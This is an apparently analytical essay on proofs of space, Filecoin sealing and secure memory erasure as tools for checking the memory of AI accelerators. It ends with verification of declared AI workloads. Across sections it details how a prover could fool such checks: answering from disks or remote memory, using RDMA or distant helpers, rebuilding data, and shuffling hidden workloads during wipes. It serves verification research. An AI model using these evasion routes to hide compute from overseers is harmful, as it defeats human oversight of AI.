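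In a memory test, a cheat would face only a few challenges, so it could drop one whole bit from a fragment. That would save only 3.4 percent of the fragment, if 0.73 bits are 2.5 percent. Dropping a second bit would make the cheat too slow for any reasonable deadline. Near full size, work rises much faster as memory is cut than in any of the memory-hard functions, where a cheat can give up half the memory for at most 1.5 times the work. However, this estimate relies on Chia's own analysis of known attacks, and the first format also looked safe until farmers had a reason to attack it.

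Grinding remains possible in the second format, but Chia has tried to make it uneconomical. A plot can no longer pass the filter several times in a row. Chia Network's *FAQ* (2026) estimates that an RTX 5090, at $3,700, could imitate only about 20 TB of storage, worth $20. One of the last two figures must be wrong, since 20 TB of storage costs more than $20. A card that makes a plot every two seconds makes 4.7 between challenges, and if each counts for 512 plots of 1 GiB, they represent 2.6 TB. The "20 TB" may be a mistake for 2 TB, which would make grinding even less attractive.

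### The fork that has not happened

Chia needs a hard fork to change formats, meaning a change of rules that every participant's software must adopt. In August 2024, Halper expected the fork around the last quarter of 2025. Chia Network later planned it for block 8,800,000, around June 1, 2026. In February 2026, it proposed block 9,562,000 instead, which it expected in November.

The fork did not happen in November. Chia Network's *Timeline* (2026), updated on December 2, still gives no release date for the required software, Chia 3.0, and no block for the fork. The February plan allowed about six months between the release and the fork. If Chia keeps that interval, the second format can't come into use before June 2027. Chia Network's *Introduction* (2026) had already stated in March that the format would probably not be final until 2027. After the fork, the old plots' chance of winning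 will gradually fall to zero over 256 days.

Farmers are therefore still using the first format, and nobody has yet had money at stake in breaking the second.

### Filling an accelerator with plots

A verifier could ask the owner of an H100 to fill its memory with plots of the second format. Making a plot on a GPU takes about 12 GB of working memory, which leaves room for 63 finished plots totaling about 68 GB. The verifier would choose a different seed for each accelerator, so the owner couldn't use the same plots to answer for two accelerators.

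The response window depends on how quickly a cheat can make a missing plot. Chia's target for an RTX 5090 is 40 TiB per day, which is 40,960 plots, or one every 2.1 seconds. If the verifier asks about one plot at random and allows more than 2.1 seconds, a single RTX 5090 with 32 GB of memory can pass without storing any plots. If the verifier asks about all 63 plots at once and allows 30 seconds, the card can leave out 14 and make them in time. A cheat with 63 cards could make all the plots in parallel, and so again pass without storing any.

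Chia offers a way to slow this down. Each plot has a "strength", and raising it by one roughly doubles the computation needed to make the plot, without changing its size. The maximum will at first be 8. On the assumption that the time doubles exactly, an RTX 5090 would need:

| Strength | Time to make one plot | Time to make 63 plots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 seconds | 2.2 minutes |
| 4 | 34 seconds | 35 minutes |
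| 8 | 9 minutes | 9.5 hours |

At strength 8, a cheat would need hundreds of times the speed of an RTX 5090 to make a plot within a window of a second or two. The honest owner therefore also faces a long setup, during which the accelerator can't do much else. But setup happens only once, and the verifier can then send challenges for months, each taking little compute. Chia therefore gives good evidence that the same amount of storage is still there.

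### Why a hard disk passes

This test does not require fast storage. Farmers can combine plots into groups, and a group stored in one file needs only two disk seeks per challenge, at about 10 milliseconds each. All 63 plots would fit in one such file. The owner could make the plots on the H100, copy them to an ordinary hard disk, and then sell the H100 or use it for something else.

Chia is designed to let hard disks pass, since it relies on people with spare disk space. Chia Network advises farmers to respond within about 8 seconds. The slowest storage it has tried to exclude is magnetic tape, which takes about 10 seconds per seek and would spend 20 of the 30 available seconds winding.

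A verifier could shorten the response window, but a disk's two seeks take only 20 milliseconds, less than a signal needs to travel 5,000 kilometers and back. If each challenge depended on the previous answer, the delays would add up, and the disk would spend 20 seconds seeking over 1,000 challenges. A solid-state drive that takes a tenth of a millisecond per read would spend only 0.2 seconds reading, while the hashing for 1,000 chains would take about 6 seconds on a processor core that computes ten million hashes per second. The hashing time would make the difference between a solid-state drive and high-bandwidth memory hard to detect, and ordinary server memory would do as well as either.

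The plots are also independent of one another, so sixty-three old computers with 1 GiB to spare could each store one plot and together give the same answers as the H100.

### Making a plot as a test of speed

Making a plot is a better test of a machine's speed than storing one. Autonomys, whose network encodes data with a modified version of Chia's plotting function, describes the encoding as limited by memory bandwidth. A verifier could send a fresh seed and give the prover three seconds to make a plot and answer a challenge about it. Checking the proof takes about a millisecond on a Raspberry Pi.

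From the daily rates that Chia Network expects, the time per plot at minimum strength is:

| Machine | Plots per day | Time per plot |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 40 TiB | 2.1 seconds |
| RTX 4090 | 30 TiB | 2.8 seconds |
| RTX 3060 | 10 TiB | 8.4 seconds |
| High-end gaming processor | 4 TiB | 21 seconds |

The ordinary processor would fail by a wide margin. But memory bandwidth can't be the only limit on the GPUs. The RTX 5090 has about 1.8 times the bandwidth of the RTX 4090 and makes plots only 1.33 times as fast, so arithmetic must account for part of the time. A prover with a fast chip and slower memory might therefore do better than the verifier expects.

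The test would also cover only the 12 GB or so that the plotting program uses. Asking for 63 plots in a row would tell a verifier little more, because the prover could reuse the same 12 GB for each plot and store the finished plots on a disk. Each increase of 1 in *k* roughly doubles the working memory needed for a single plot. At *k* = 30 a plot would need about 48 GB, which would rule out both gaming cards unless they moved data in and out during the run. Chia doesn't need such plots, and nobody has published timings for them on an H100.

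## Filecoin: proving a stored copy again and again

A Chia plot's only use is to prove that it takes up space. Filecoin, by contrast, is a storage network with its own cryptocurrency that pays "storage providers" to keep customers' files and audits the providers every day. Its proofs use labeled graphs, an older approach than Chia's tables.

### Labels, a commitment and random checks

*Proofs of Space* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical free email service that discourages fake accounts by requiring users to set aside 100 GB of disk space per address. The user's computer labels a graph that is hard to pebble, commits to the labels with a hash tree, and reveals a few randomly chosen labels whenever the service requests them. This avoids having to send each user 100 GB of random data.

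A user can still delete the labels and rebuild them before each audit, so the definition has to cover both storage and work. Protocol Labs' *Filecoin Proof of Useful Space* (2023), a report from the company that created Filecoin, calls a proof (*N₀*, *T*, *p*)-sound if a prover that keeps at most *N₀* units between audits, and takes at most *T* steps to answer one, passes with probability less than *p*. If an honest prover stores *N* units, the space gap is

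*ε* = (*N* − *N₀*)/*N*

The first constructions guaranteed only a tiny fraction of the storage a prover claimed. Ren and Devadas put the ratio of claimed to provable storage at 2 × 256 × 25.3 × log *N*. For 80 GB of 32-byte labels, that is about 400,000, so a verifier could be sure of only 200 KB. Their stacked expanders raised the provable share to about a third, or 27 GB. But Reyzin (2024) points out in *Proofs of Space with Maximal Hardness* that this result holds only if a cheating prover has little temporary memory while it answers.

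*Tight Proofs of Space and Replication* (Fisch, 2018) gives each layer of the stack its own depth-robust graph, which removes that condition and lets the designer make the gap as small as they want. The number of layers grows only with log(1/*ε*), and the bound holds even against a cheater with unlimited processors. Like the earlier proofs, Fisch's proof treats the hash function as a random oracle. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (Ball and Guan, 2026) shows how to avoid that assumption.

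### Separate copies of one file

A customer who pays for three copies of a file also has to worry that the provider might keep one copy and use it to answer all three audits. In *Proof of Replication*, Benet, Dalrymple and Greco (2017) proposed that the provider encode each copy differently and prove that it stores every encoded version. This works only if the space gap is small, because a provider that could pass with half the claimed space could sell two copies and keep the equivalent of one.

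Even a tight proof can't guarantee real redundancy, as *PoReps* (2018) explains. Suppose the two encoded copies are *R* = *D* + *e* and *R′* = *D* + *e′*, where *D* is the file and *e* and *e′* are the labels. A perverse provider could store *R* and the difference *R* − *R′*, and still answer every question about both copies. But the difference equals *e* − *e′*, which contains no information about the file, so if *R* were lost, the file would be too. Storing the copies this way saves no space, and Filecoin relies on providers having no reason to do it.

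### Sealing a sector

Filecoin calls the encoding "sealing" and applies it to sectors of 32 or 64 GiB. A 32 GiB sector has 2^30 blocks of 32 bytes each. The provider proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a hash tree over the data. Hash its root together with the provider's identity, the sector's number and fresh randomness from the blockchain. The result, *τ*, ensures that two copies of the same data get different labels.
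2. Compute 11 layers of 2^30 labels each. A label is the SHA-256 hash of *τ*, the node's position and the labels of its parents. Six parents are earlier nodes in the same layer, including the one just before. From the second layer on, another eight come from the previous layer.
3. Add the labels of the last layer to the data, block by block. The result is the replica, which the provider will store.
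4. Hash the labels that each position has across the layers into one value, and build a tree over these values. Build a second tree over the replica, and publish a hash of the two roots.
5. Wait 75 minutes, then read random challenges from the blockchain. For each of 176 positions, look up the labels in every layer, the labels of the parents, the data block and the replica block.
6. Compress all this into a SNARK, a short proof that a computation was correct, which anyone can check quickly without repeating it.

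The addition in step 3 is modulo a large prime. With a prime of 23, a data block of 9 and a label of 20 would give 6, and anyone who knew the label could subtract it to get the 9 back.

The challenges leave a small chance that fraud goes undetected. If 3.9 percent of the labels in some layer are wrong, 176 random positions miss all of them about once in 1,100 attempts. Filecoin therefore takes a deposit worth 20 days of the sector's expected rewards and destroys it if the proof is late or invalid. By Protocol Labs' formula, a deposit of about half a day's rewards would be enough to make cheating unprofitable.

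The 75-minute wait prevents a provider from learning the challenges, putting false labels everywhere except the challenged positions, and then rewriting the last few blocks of the chain so that its commitment seems to come first. A memory test doesn't need the wait, because the verifier picks the challenges itself.

The table gives the times and hardware for a 32 GiB sector from Filecoin's *Sealing pipeline* and Filecoin's *Hardware requirements*.

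| Stage | Steps above | Time | Main hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreCommit 1 | 1–3 | about 3 hours | one processor core or a small group, 64 GiB of memory, 384 GiB of fast disk |
| PreCommit 2 | 4 | 10–20 minutes | GPU |
| WaitSeed | 5 | 75 minutes | none |
| Commit 1 | 5 | seconds | processor |
| Commit 2 | 6 | not given | GPU with 11 GiB, about 192 GiB of memory |

A provider can seal many sectors at the same time. Filecoin's *Sealing rate* gives the example of a server that labels 15 sectors at once in three hours, a rate of 3.75 TiB per day.

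### Why sealing has to be slow

*Stacked DRG PoRep*, part of Filecoin's specification, requires an audit's timeout to be longer than it takes to answer honestly but shorter than it takes to make a replica, so that a provider can't rebuild a deleted sector in time to answer.

The timeout should be compared with less than the full three hours, because a cheat can keep any selection of labels from any layer. If it stores less than 80 percent of what an honest provider stores, some of the final labels are missing, and rebuilding them requires labels from the layer before. Because of the expander, any set of up to a third of the nodes in one layer depends on at least twice as many in the previous one, so the number of labels needed tends to grow with each step back. Stored labels can slow this growth, but the cheat doesn't have enough of them for all 11 layers. In some layer, the missing labels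 it needs reach 80 percent of the nodes. Depth-robustness then guarantees a chain through a fifth of the layer, about 215 million labels, which the cheat must compute in order.

Protocol Labs proves that at least a tenth of the possible challenges lead to such a chain. But the chain contains only 1/55 of the labels in a sector. At the usual speed, a provider computes that many labels in a little over three minutes.

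### Faster hashing

Filecoin's stricter audit allows 30 seconds. To test whether a special chip could beat that limit, Protocol Labs assumes a chip that hashes 7.5 GB per second in sequence. Each label takes 37 inputs of 32 bytes, because Filecoin repeats the 14 parents to make the hash longer. At that speed, the chain takes about 34 seconds. Protocol Labs gets 35.7 seconds because it rounds up the time per input. A chip 13 percent faster than the assumed one would finish within the limit and void the guarantee.

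Ordinary processors are much slower than that. *Filecoin Optimized Sealing*, an experimental program, needs at least 2,560 clock cycles per label on recent AMD processors. At 3.5 GHz, all 11 layers take at least 144 minutes. At 6 GHz, roughly the highest speed of a desktop processor, they take at least 84 minutes, and the guaranteed chain takes 92 seconds.

More hardware produces more sectors but doesn't finish any of them sooner. The processor's hashing instruction takes four cycles, but a new one can start every cycle, so the program hashes four sectors per core at once. On a 32-core processor, it labels 64 sectors in three and a half hours, within a few percent of the minimum time at that clock speed.

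The same program shows that sealing doesn't need fast memory. A node's parents depend only on its position, so the program can work out long in advance which labels it will have to read. It keeps most of the labels on 12 solid-state drives and fetches them early. For one sector, it reads about 5 TB of parent labels over three hours, or less than 0.5 GB/s.

### Two kinds of audit

After sealing, a provider faces two kinds of audit, which Filecoin calls WindowPoSt and WinningPoSt. "PoSt" stands for proof of spacetime.

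| | WindowPoSt | WinningPoSt |
|---|---|---|
| When | every 24 hours | when the provider wins the right to add a block |
| Sectors | all of them, in groups of up to 2,349 | one at random |
| Challenges per sector | 10 | 66 |
| Time from challenge to deadline | 40 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Chance of passing with under 80 percent stored and no long rebuild | up to 35% | up to 0.1% |
| Why cheating should fail | rebuilding costs more than storing | rebuilding takes too long |

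For WindowPoSt, Filecoin divides the day into 48 half-hour windows and assigns each group of sectors to one of them. The provider learns the challenges ten minutes before its window opens. To save computation, the network accepts most of these proofs without checking them, but anyone can dispute one within 15 hours.

Forty minutes is too long to rule out rebuilding, because the chip that Protocol Labs imagines could compute all 11 layers from scratch in about 31 minutes. The argument therefore depends on cheating costing more than honest storage. Protocol Labs estimates that labeling a sector costs 11.4 cents on a $10,000 server that lasts two years. A cheat has to do at least a fifty-fifth of that work in 65 percent of audits, which comes to 0.135 cents per day. At Protocol Labs' price of $18 per terabyte for disks that last two years, with a quarter extra for redundancy, honest storage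 costs 0.106 cents per day, so cheating costs only about 1.3 times as much. Protocol Labs reports a ratio of 3.15, but its figure for the cost of storage doesn't follow from its own prices.

Reyzin has since proved that a cheater must redo at least 2.24/11 of the labeling, or about 20 percent, up from 0.2/11 in the earlier proof. This raises the margin to about 14. His bound is on total work, which a cheater can spread over many processors, so it doesn't help with the 30-second audit.

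Faster sealing programs bring the margin back down. A machine that labels 64 sectors in three and a half hours is 3.7 times as fast as the $10,000 server. If it cost the same, the margin would fall to about 4, and storing would no longer have been provably cheaper under the earlier bound.

### Spacetime as a resource

Filecoin uses "proof of spacetime" for a schedule of repeated audits. Moran and Orlov, in *Simple Proofs of Space-Time and Rational Proofs of Storage*, had already defined the term more precisely. For them, spacetime is an amount of storage multiplied by the time for which the prover reserves it and can't use it for anything else. If one unit of spacetime costs as much as *γ* units of computing, a prover that stores *s* units for one unit of time and does *x* units of work spends

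*γ* · *s* + *x*

The proof shows that this total reached some minimum, but the prover may divide it between storage and computing in any proportion. The designer therefore has to make the initial computation so expensive that storing the result costs less than recomputing it.

In the graph-based proofs that Moran and Orlov discuss, the initial work is roughly proportional to the amount of storage. If audits came only once a month, a provider might save money by deleting the stored data and redoing the initial work for each audit. In Moran and Orlov's own scheme, the designer can increase the initial work without changing the amount of storage, so audits can be weeks apart.

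The disadvantage is that the prover must read its entire table for every audit. Moran and Orlov estimate that reading 100 GB from a consumer hard disk takes about ten minutes, which they consider acceptable for audits hours or weeks apart.

### What happens between audits

Filecoin audits each sector once a day, during a half-hour window that the provider knows in advance. The provider could delete a sector after one window and seal it again before the next. To reseal a sector that contains a customer's file, it would also need the original data, which takes up as much space as the replica. But Filecoin also lets providers earn rewards on unused capacity by sealing sectors full of zeros, and a provider that cheated on those would need to store almost nothing between audits.

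WinningPoSt is harder to plan for because a provider can't predict when it will be challenged or on which sector. According to Protocol Labs' analysis, a provider that deletes a tenth of its sectors loses about a tenth of its expected profit from these blocks.

A provider can also move the replica without deleting it. Each challenge requires one 32-byte block and its path through a tree of ten levels, so 66 challenges take at most about 660 reads. A hard disk that needs 10 milliseconds per read can do them in under seven seconds. The provider could move the replica from fast memory to a disk as soon as sealing ends, or to a machine in another country, and the audits would look the same.

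Filecoin discourages missed audits with fees. In 2023 a provider paid three and a half days' rewards for each day that a known fault continued, and lost the sector after 14 faulty deadlines in a row. But a provider that sent no proof for a group of healthy sectors paid no fee the first time, and only stopped earning rewards until the sectors recovered.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent upgrades have changed fees and costs more than the proofs themselves. In 2025 Filecoin set the fee for ending a sector early at 8.5 percent of the provider's initial pledge, with some exceptions. The old fee was the sector's past rewards, up to 90 days' worth. Vaughan (2025), in *Filecoin News 113*, reported that providers could cut their costs per sector two- to fourfold by submitting sealing proofs in batches.

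An upgrade on May 27, 2026 let programs on the blockchain check the health and expiration date of any sector (Filecoin, 2026). An outside verifier could use this to act automatically when a provider fails an audit. Filecoin's release notes list three other changes in the upgrade, which concern signatures, a computing instruction and transaction fees. None of the four changes alters sealing or the audits.

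### One challenge for any number of files

In Fisch's scheme, the number of challenges grows with the number of files. Ateniese, Baldimtsi and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Scalability in Decentralized Storage*, need only one challenge in total. They encode each file slowly, as Filecoin does, but then treat the encoded blocks as the coefficients of a polynomial. Blocks of 4, 1 and 3 would become

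*f(X)* = 4 + *X* + 3*X*²

If the verifier sends the point 2, the prover must answer *f*(2) = 18. Changing any block would change the answer. With several files, the prover evaluates every polynomial at the same point.

For *d* blocks of *b* bits and a challenge of *q* bits, the prover needs about *d*(*b* − *q*) bits of memory, minus a small constant. With 128-bit challenges and 1,280-bit blocks, the prover must store about 90 percent of the file. As in Filecoin, the verifier must also set a deadline shorter than the encoding time. Otherwise, if the original file is compressible, the prover could store the compressed version and redo the encoding.

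Evaluating the polynomial directly means reading the whole file. To avoid this, Ateniese and colleagues convert the polynomial into a larger data structure from which the prover can compute any value with few reads. The honest prover needs extra storage because the structure is larger than the files by a factor that grows as a root of the number of blocks in each file. They concede that for a single file, their scheme may do no better than Fisch's or slightly worse.

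### Sealed sectors in an accelerator

Two 32 GiB sectors would fill 68.7 GB of an H100's memory. Filecoin's time limits are extremely long compared with the 24 milliseconds in which the chip can read all 80 GB:

| Interval | Length | Scans of the H100's memory |
|---|---|---|
| WinningPoSt window | 30 seconds | 1,250 |
| WindowPoSt, challenge to deadline | 40 minutes | 100,000 |
| Labeling one sector | 3 hours | 450,000 |
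| Time between daily audits | 24 hours | 3.6 million |

The H100 would also be poorly suited to labeling. As with scrypt, each hash depends on the previous one, and an ordinary processor with special SHA-256 instructions would probably be faster. The owner could seal the sectors on that processor and never copy them to the accelerator.

Filecoin's argument from cost fails for accelerator memory. Halper's estimate for Chia uses a rental price of $30 an hour for eight H100s. At that price, keeping one accelerator idle for a day costs $90. Labeling two sectors costs 23 cents, and storing them on disk costs about 0.2 cents per day. An owner trying to minimize costs would therefore use the accelerator for other work and answer the audits from disk. To prevent this, a verifier has to rely on time limits short enough to exclude slower storage.

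The owner cannot run a language model directly from weights stored in a sealed sector, because sealing encodes the data with the labels of the last layer. Unsealing repeats the labeling and takes as long, which is far too slow for running a model. Fisch's ZigZag variant makes decoding much faster than encoding but needs about twice as many layers, and the model would still need a decoded copy to work from. Pietrzak (2018) designed proofs in which most of the space can hold a backup of useful data. This works for an archive, but a model would again need a decoded copy.

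As long as the test data stays in memory, the accelerator can do little else. The verifier could limit the loss by testing briefly at unpredictable times. A one-minute test each day would take up 0.07 percent of the accelerator's time, but three hours of labeling on the accelerator each day would take up an eighth. Frequent tests therefore need a much faster way to fill the memory than Filecoin's.

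They also need an audit that reads the whole memory. Moran and Orlov's scheme and direct evaluation of a polynomial both do this. A full read is slow on a disk, where 80 GB takes nine minutes at 150 MB/s, but an H100 might need little more than 24 milliseconds if its arithmetic kept up.

However, evaluating a polynomial is easy to split between machines. One machine can store the first half of the coefficients and another the second half. Each evaluates its own part, and the second multiplies its result by a power of the challenge point before they add the two. They exchange only one number, so a group of slower machines with enough total bandwidth could give the same answer just as quickly.

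## Erasure proofs tried on H200 GPUs

In a proof of secure erasure, the prover has to fill all of its memory with the verifier's data, which leaves no room for anything else. In Filecoin, the verifier fills only part of the machine, so a storage provider can answer audits from any memory it chooses. In 2026 the engineering company Amodo Design tried a secure erasure protocol on a server with NVIDIA H200 accelerators.

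### Full memory and minimum capacity

Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed erasure proofs in 2010 for sensors and other cheap devices without secure hardware. Malware can misreport what is in a device's memory, but it can't survive if the device overwrites every byte. Perito and Tsudik therefore regarded erasure as a form of attestation, a check on a device's memory contents, according to *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019).

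In their protocol, the verifier sends as many random bits as the device has memory. The device then computes a keyed hash of everything it received, using the last bits to arrive as the key. It can't start hashing until it has the key, so it has to store all the earlier bits until then. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, note that the security argument is informal and doesn't specify what properties the keyed hash must have.

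To conclude that a device is clean, the verifier must also know how much memory the device has. A capacity test doesn't need that number, because a prover that holds 79 GB of data it can't compress or rebuild has at least 79 GB of memory.

A device could also cheat by getting its answers from another machine. For years, designers assumed that the verifier would prevent this by isolating the device, for example in an enclosure that blocks radio signals. In 2019 Rolando Trujillo-Rasua instead proposed distance bounding, which times many short exchanges so that an answer from far away arrives too late. However, a device could cheat his protocol by discarding data that later challenges could no longer reach. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) fixed this flaw and presented the first protocols that provably resist a distant helper.

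Before Amodo's tests, erasure proofs had been tried only on very small hardware. Gil-Pons and his co-authors ran seven protocols on three microcontrollers with at most 440 KB of memory. The protocols took several seconds on the slower devices, and none was best in every setting. Constant factors that theorists usually ignore affected the results more than the literature had suggested, and they matter even more on an accelerator.

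### Sending the data or generating it

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, Amodo's account of its tests, estimates that a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours to deliver the 500 TB needed to fill a whole rack. Amodo therefore generates the data on the device from a short seed.

For a single accelerator, sending the data may be better than having the prover generate it from a seed. A 400-gigabit link could fill an H100's 80 GB in 1.6 seconds, while generating the data would probably take minutes. The verifier could produce the stream from a secret key, so it wouldn't need to store a copy, and the prover couldn't rebuild a missing block without the key. But few verifiers have such a fast link to the machine they are testing, and a distant verifier would usually have to send a seed.

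### The Bursuc protocol

The verifier and the prover agree on a graph, on *m* of its nodes whose labels the prover will store, and on a time limit. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends a seed, which determines the hash function.
2. The prover labels the graph, as in the graph-based proofs of space, and fills its memory with the *m* chosen labels.
3. The verifier asks for one of these labels at random and times the answer.
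4. They repeat step 3 for *r* rounds. The verifier accepts if every answer was correct and on time.

The distant helper may have unlimited memory and computing power and may rewrite the device's memory between rounds, but it can't act between a challenge and the deadline.

An ordinary depth-robust graph keeps at least one long path after a cheat discards labels. That isn't enough here, because the verifier asks for only one label per round and would rarely hit the end of that path. Bursuc and colleagues therefore require many long paths. If a cheat stores only *s* labels, from anywhere in the graph, then at least *m* − *s* of the labels the verifier might ask for must each lie at the end of a path of at least *γ* missing labels. Let *q* be the number of hashes the cheat can compute before the deadline. It can't answer any of these challenges as long as

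*q* < *γ*

The cheat then passes all *r* rounds with a probability of about (*s*/*m*)^*r*. For a device with 100 KB of memory and 6 KB of malware, 112 rounds bring this probability below one in a thousand. To catch a prover that leaves out 1 GB of an H100's 80 GB with the same confidence, the verifier needs about 550 rounds, which take roughly half a second at a millisecond each.

These figures assume that the cheat gives only real labels to the hash function and never guesses. Without that assumption, the proof covers only *w* − log₂ *m* − log₂ *q* bits of each *w*-bit label. For an H100 with 256-bit labels and a *q* of about 40,000, that is 209 bits, so the verifier could be sure of only 65 of the 80 GB. Bursuc and colleagues consider this restriction on the cheat plausible and leave closing the gap to future work.

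### Overwriting labels in place

Most labels in the graph are intermediate steps, and a prover that has to fill its whole memory has nowhere to keep them. The graph therefore has to allow labelling in place, using hardly any memory beyond what the final labels will occupy.

Bursuc and colleagues do this with butterfly graphs, which combine labels in pairs. Suppose two locations hold the labels *a* and *b*. The prover computes two new labels from *a* and *b*, using a different node number for each, and overwrites both locations with them. This needs temporary space for only one label. With four locations, the prover first pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, then 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Every label then depends on all four original labels.

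The full graph is recursive. Each size consists of two copies of the next smaller one, with butterflies carrying labels from the first copy into the second. The long paths run through both copies, so they double in length each time the graph doubles in size. To end up with 2^*k* labels that the verifier can ask for, the prover has to compute

(*k*² + *k* + 3) · 2^(*k*+1) − 2

hashes in total. That is about 2(*k*² + *k* + 3) hashes for every label it keeps.

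### From a Raspberry Pi to 130 GiB

Amodo first tried the protocol on a Raspberry Pi 5 with 2 GB of memory. An ordinary program can't fill a computer's memory, because the operating system decides where data goes and may move it to disk or stop the program. The engineers therefore built the eraser into the core of a stripped-down Linux, which the Pi loaded over the network. The eraser overwrote more than 1,900 MB of memory and all of an attached solid-state drive. To save working space, it writes each node's number and list of predecessors where the node's label will go, then overwrites them with the label.

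On the larger server, the engineers compared hash functions on inputs of 56 to 192 bytes, since labelling consists of a huge number of short hashes. They chose BLAKE3 for the H200s and a function built from AES encryption for the server's 32-core AMD processor, which has special circuits for AES.

samdorey writes that the hash function doesn't have to be cryptographically strong as long as it behaves like a random oracle. But that is a very strong requirement, and the AES function doesn't clearly meet it. The prover must know the AES key to compute labels, and anyone who knows the key can also run AES backward. This may not give a cheat any useful shortcut, but the security proof doesn't cover such a function.

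Amodo then calculated how long it would take to fill 130 GiB, about the capacity of one H200, at the speed it had measured for the AES function on the server's processor. That much memory holds 4.4 billion 32-byte labels. The graph requires 9.1 trillion hashes, more than 2,000 for every label that stays in memory. At 40.9 million hashes per second, computing them would take about 61 hours.

### Splitting the memory into chunks

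The single large graph gives far more protection than the verifier needs. Its paths are over 4 billion labels long, so a cheat would take more than a minute and a half to rebuild one missing label. Amodo assumes a response window of 1 millisecond, in which the processor can compute 40,900 hashes, so a path of 65,536 labels, the next power of two, is long enough.

Amodo therefore divides the memory into chunks and gives each its own small graph. Bursuc and colleagues had shown that separate graphs placed side by side keep the required property, and had proposed a light version of their protocol with only 16 labels per graph. The table shows how the work grows with graph size. Its last column gives the time to compute a path of length *γ* at 40.9 million hashes per second, and the response window must be shorter than this.

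| Labels per graph (*γ*) | Chunk size | Hashes per stored label | Time to rebuild a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 512 bytes | 46 | 0.4 microseconds |
| 65,536 | 2 MiB | 550 | 1.6 milliseconds |
| 2,097,152 | 64 MiB | 930 | 51 milliseconds |
| 4.3 billion | 128 GiB | 2,118 | 105 seconds |

Chunks of 2 MiB cut the hashing almost fourfold, and the processor can work on many chunks at once. For the H200s, Amodo uses graphs of 32,768 labels, with several threads sharing each graph. Amodo scales up its measurements to estimate that filling everything except the disks in a GB200 compute tray, one shelf in a rack of newer NVIDIA accelerators, would take 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes.

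Amodo corrected its first results because the original calculation had left out part of the requirement that the prover fill its memory only with labels that take at least *γ* hashes to rebuild. The 43-minute figure comes from the corrected calculation, but it is still extrapolated from the H200 server, and Amodo doesn't report running the protocol on a GB200.

Chunks also reduce the verifier's work. The prover doesn't commit to its labels, so the verifier has to compute every label it asks for. With one large graph, it would have to repeat all 61 hours of work. If the graph is split into chunks, it computes only those it will ask about, which takes about 0.9 seconds per chunk on one thread. The 550 rounds for an H100 would take about eight minutes of computation, which the verifier can do in advance.

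### Sequential hashes and extra GPUs

Whether *q* < *γ* holds depends on how one counts the hashes. Amodo's 40.9 million per second appears to be the speed of a single thread. If it were the combined speed of all 32 threads, filling 130 GiB in chunks would still take 16 hours, which doesn't fit with 43 minutes for a much larger tray. But if each of the 32 threads runs at that speed, together they can compute 1.3 million hashes in a millisecond, 20 times as many as *γ*. If all of these counted, the server could cheat without help.

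They shouldn't all count, because *γ* is the length of a path, and the cheat can't finish it sooner by using 31 more threads or a thousand more GPUs. Bursuc and colleagues prove their theorem only for a cheat that makes fewer than *γ* hash calls in total. But their proof works by showing that the calls along the path must happen in order, so the result should also hold for a cheat that makes many other calls in parallel. In the more cautious version of the bound, each doubling of the cheat's hashing power would reduce the guaranteed capacity of an H100 by only about 0.3 GB.

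Faster sequential hashing is a bigger threat than more GPUs. The margin between 65,536 and 40,900 is a factor of 1.6, so a chip that computed a single chain of AES hashes 1.6 times as fast as Amodo's processor could rebuild missing labels in time. Filecoin has a similar problem with fast hashing chips, but here, making the paths 16 times as long to widen the margin would require only 54 percent more hashing.

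A distant verifier can use the same arithmetic. If a signal takes 33 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometers and back, the cheat can compute about 1.35 million hashes in that time. The verifier can then use graphs with 2,097,152 labels, which take 1.7 times as much work to fill as Amodo's.

### What a millisecond rules out

Amodo assumed the 1-millisecond window as a safe overestimate of the round trip to a verifier inside the data center. It prevents the prover from rebuilding labels, but the prover can read most kinds of storage much faster than that. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, gives read times of about 100 nanoseconds for ordinary server memory and 3 microseconds for a very fast solid-state drive. A prover could make 300 consecutive reads from that drive within the window. A hard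 disk would be too slow, at about 10 milliseconds per read.

Memory in another machine would also be fast enough. Data centers use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read another's memory over the network without involving the other's processor. A round trip takes 1 to 2 microseconds. A helper outside the building could pass as well, since light can travel to a point 150 kilometers away and back in a millisecond.

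A shorter window could exclude flash drives and RDMA, but not the server's own memory. High-bandwidth memory uses the same basic type of memory cell, so a single read takes about the same time from either, and this protocol requests only one 32-byte label at a time.

Filling the memory doesn't test bandwidth either. A 2 MiB chunk fits in a processor's cache, so the prover can do nearly all its reading and writing there and send only the finished labels to main memory. Filling a GB200 accelerator's 192 GB in 43 minutes takes an average of 75 MB/s. A hard disk can write that fast, while the accelerator's memory delivers 8 TB/s.

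### Wiping machines that run declared workloads

Amodo wants to help inspectors check what known accelerators have been computing, for example under an agreement between rival states. It isn't trying to identify accelerators. In Cankaya's proposal, the operator of a data center declares its workloads, and devices called network taps record hashes of all traffic into and out of groups of machines. The verifier later picks random samples, and separate computers repeat the declared work to test whether it produces the recorded traffic.

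*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) argues that enough of these checks would leave the operator no time or spare computing power for hidden workloads. Hidden workloads also need somewhere to store their data. If the verifier has the machines wiped, the operator loses any undeclared model or half-finished training run in memory and has to bring it back in through a tapped link.

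The operator could get around this by wiping the machines one at a time, moving the hidden data to the second disk while filling the first, then moving it back. The same trick works between accelerators, servers or trays, wherever the verifier can't see the traffic between them. So all the memory in the group has to be full at the same time, and the verifier must ask for labels from all of it in an unpredictable order.

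Filling all the memories at once also partly makes up for the long response window, because the prover can't keep the accelerator's labels in server memory or on a drive if other labels already fill both. This works only if the verifier knows about every memory in the group and can cut the group off from the outside. Cankaya would either physically disconnect the machines or detect RDMA by its delay. A local read takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds, and timing on a carefully tuned connection varies by tens to a few hundred nanoseconds, so an extra microsecond from RDMA should be detectable. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has demonstrated this detection between servers.

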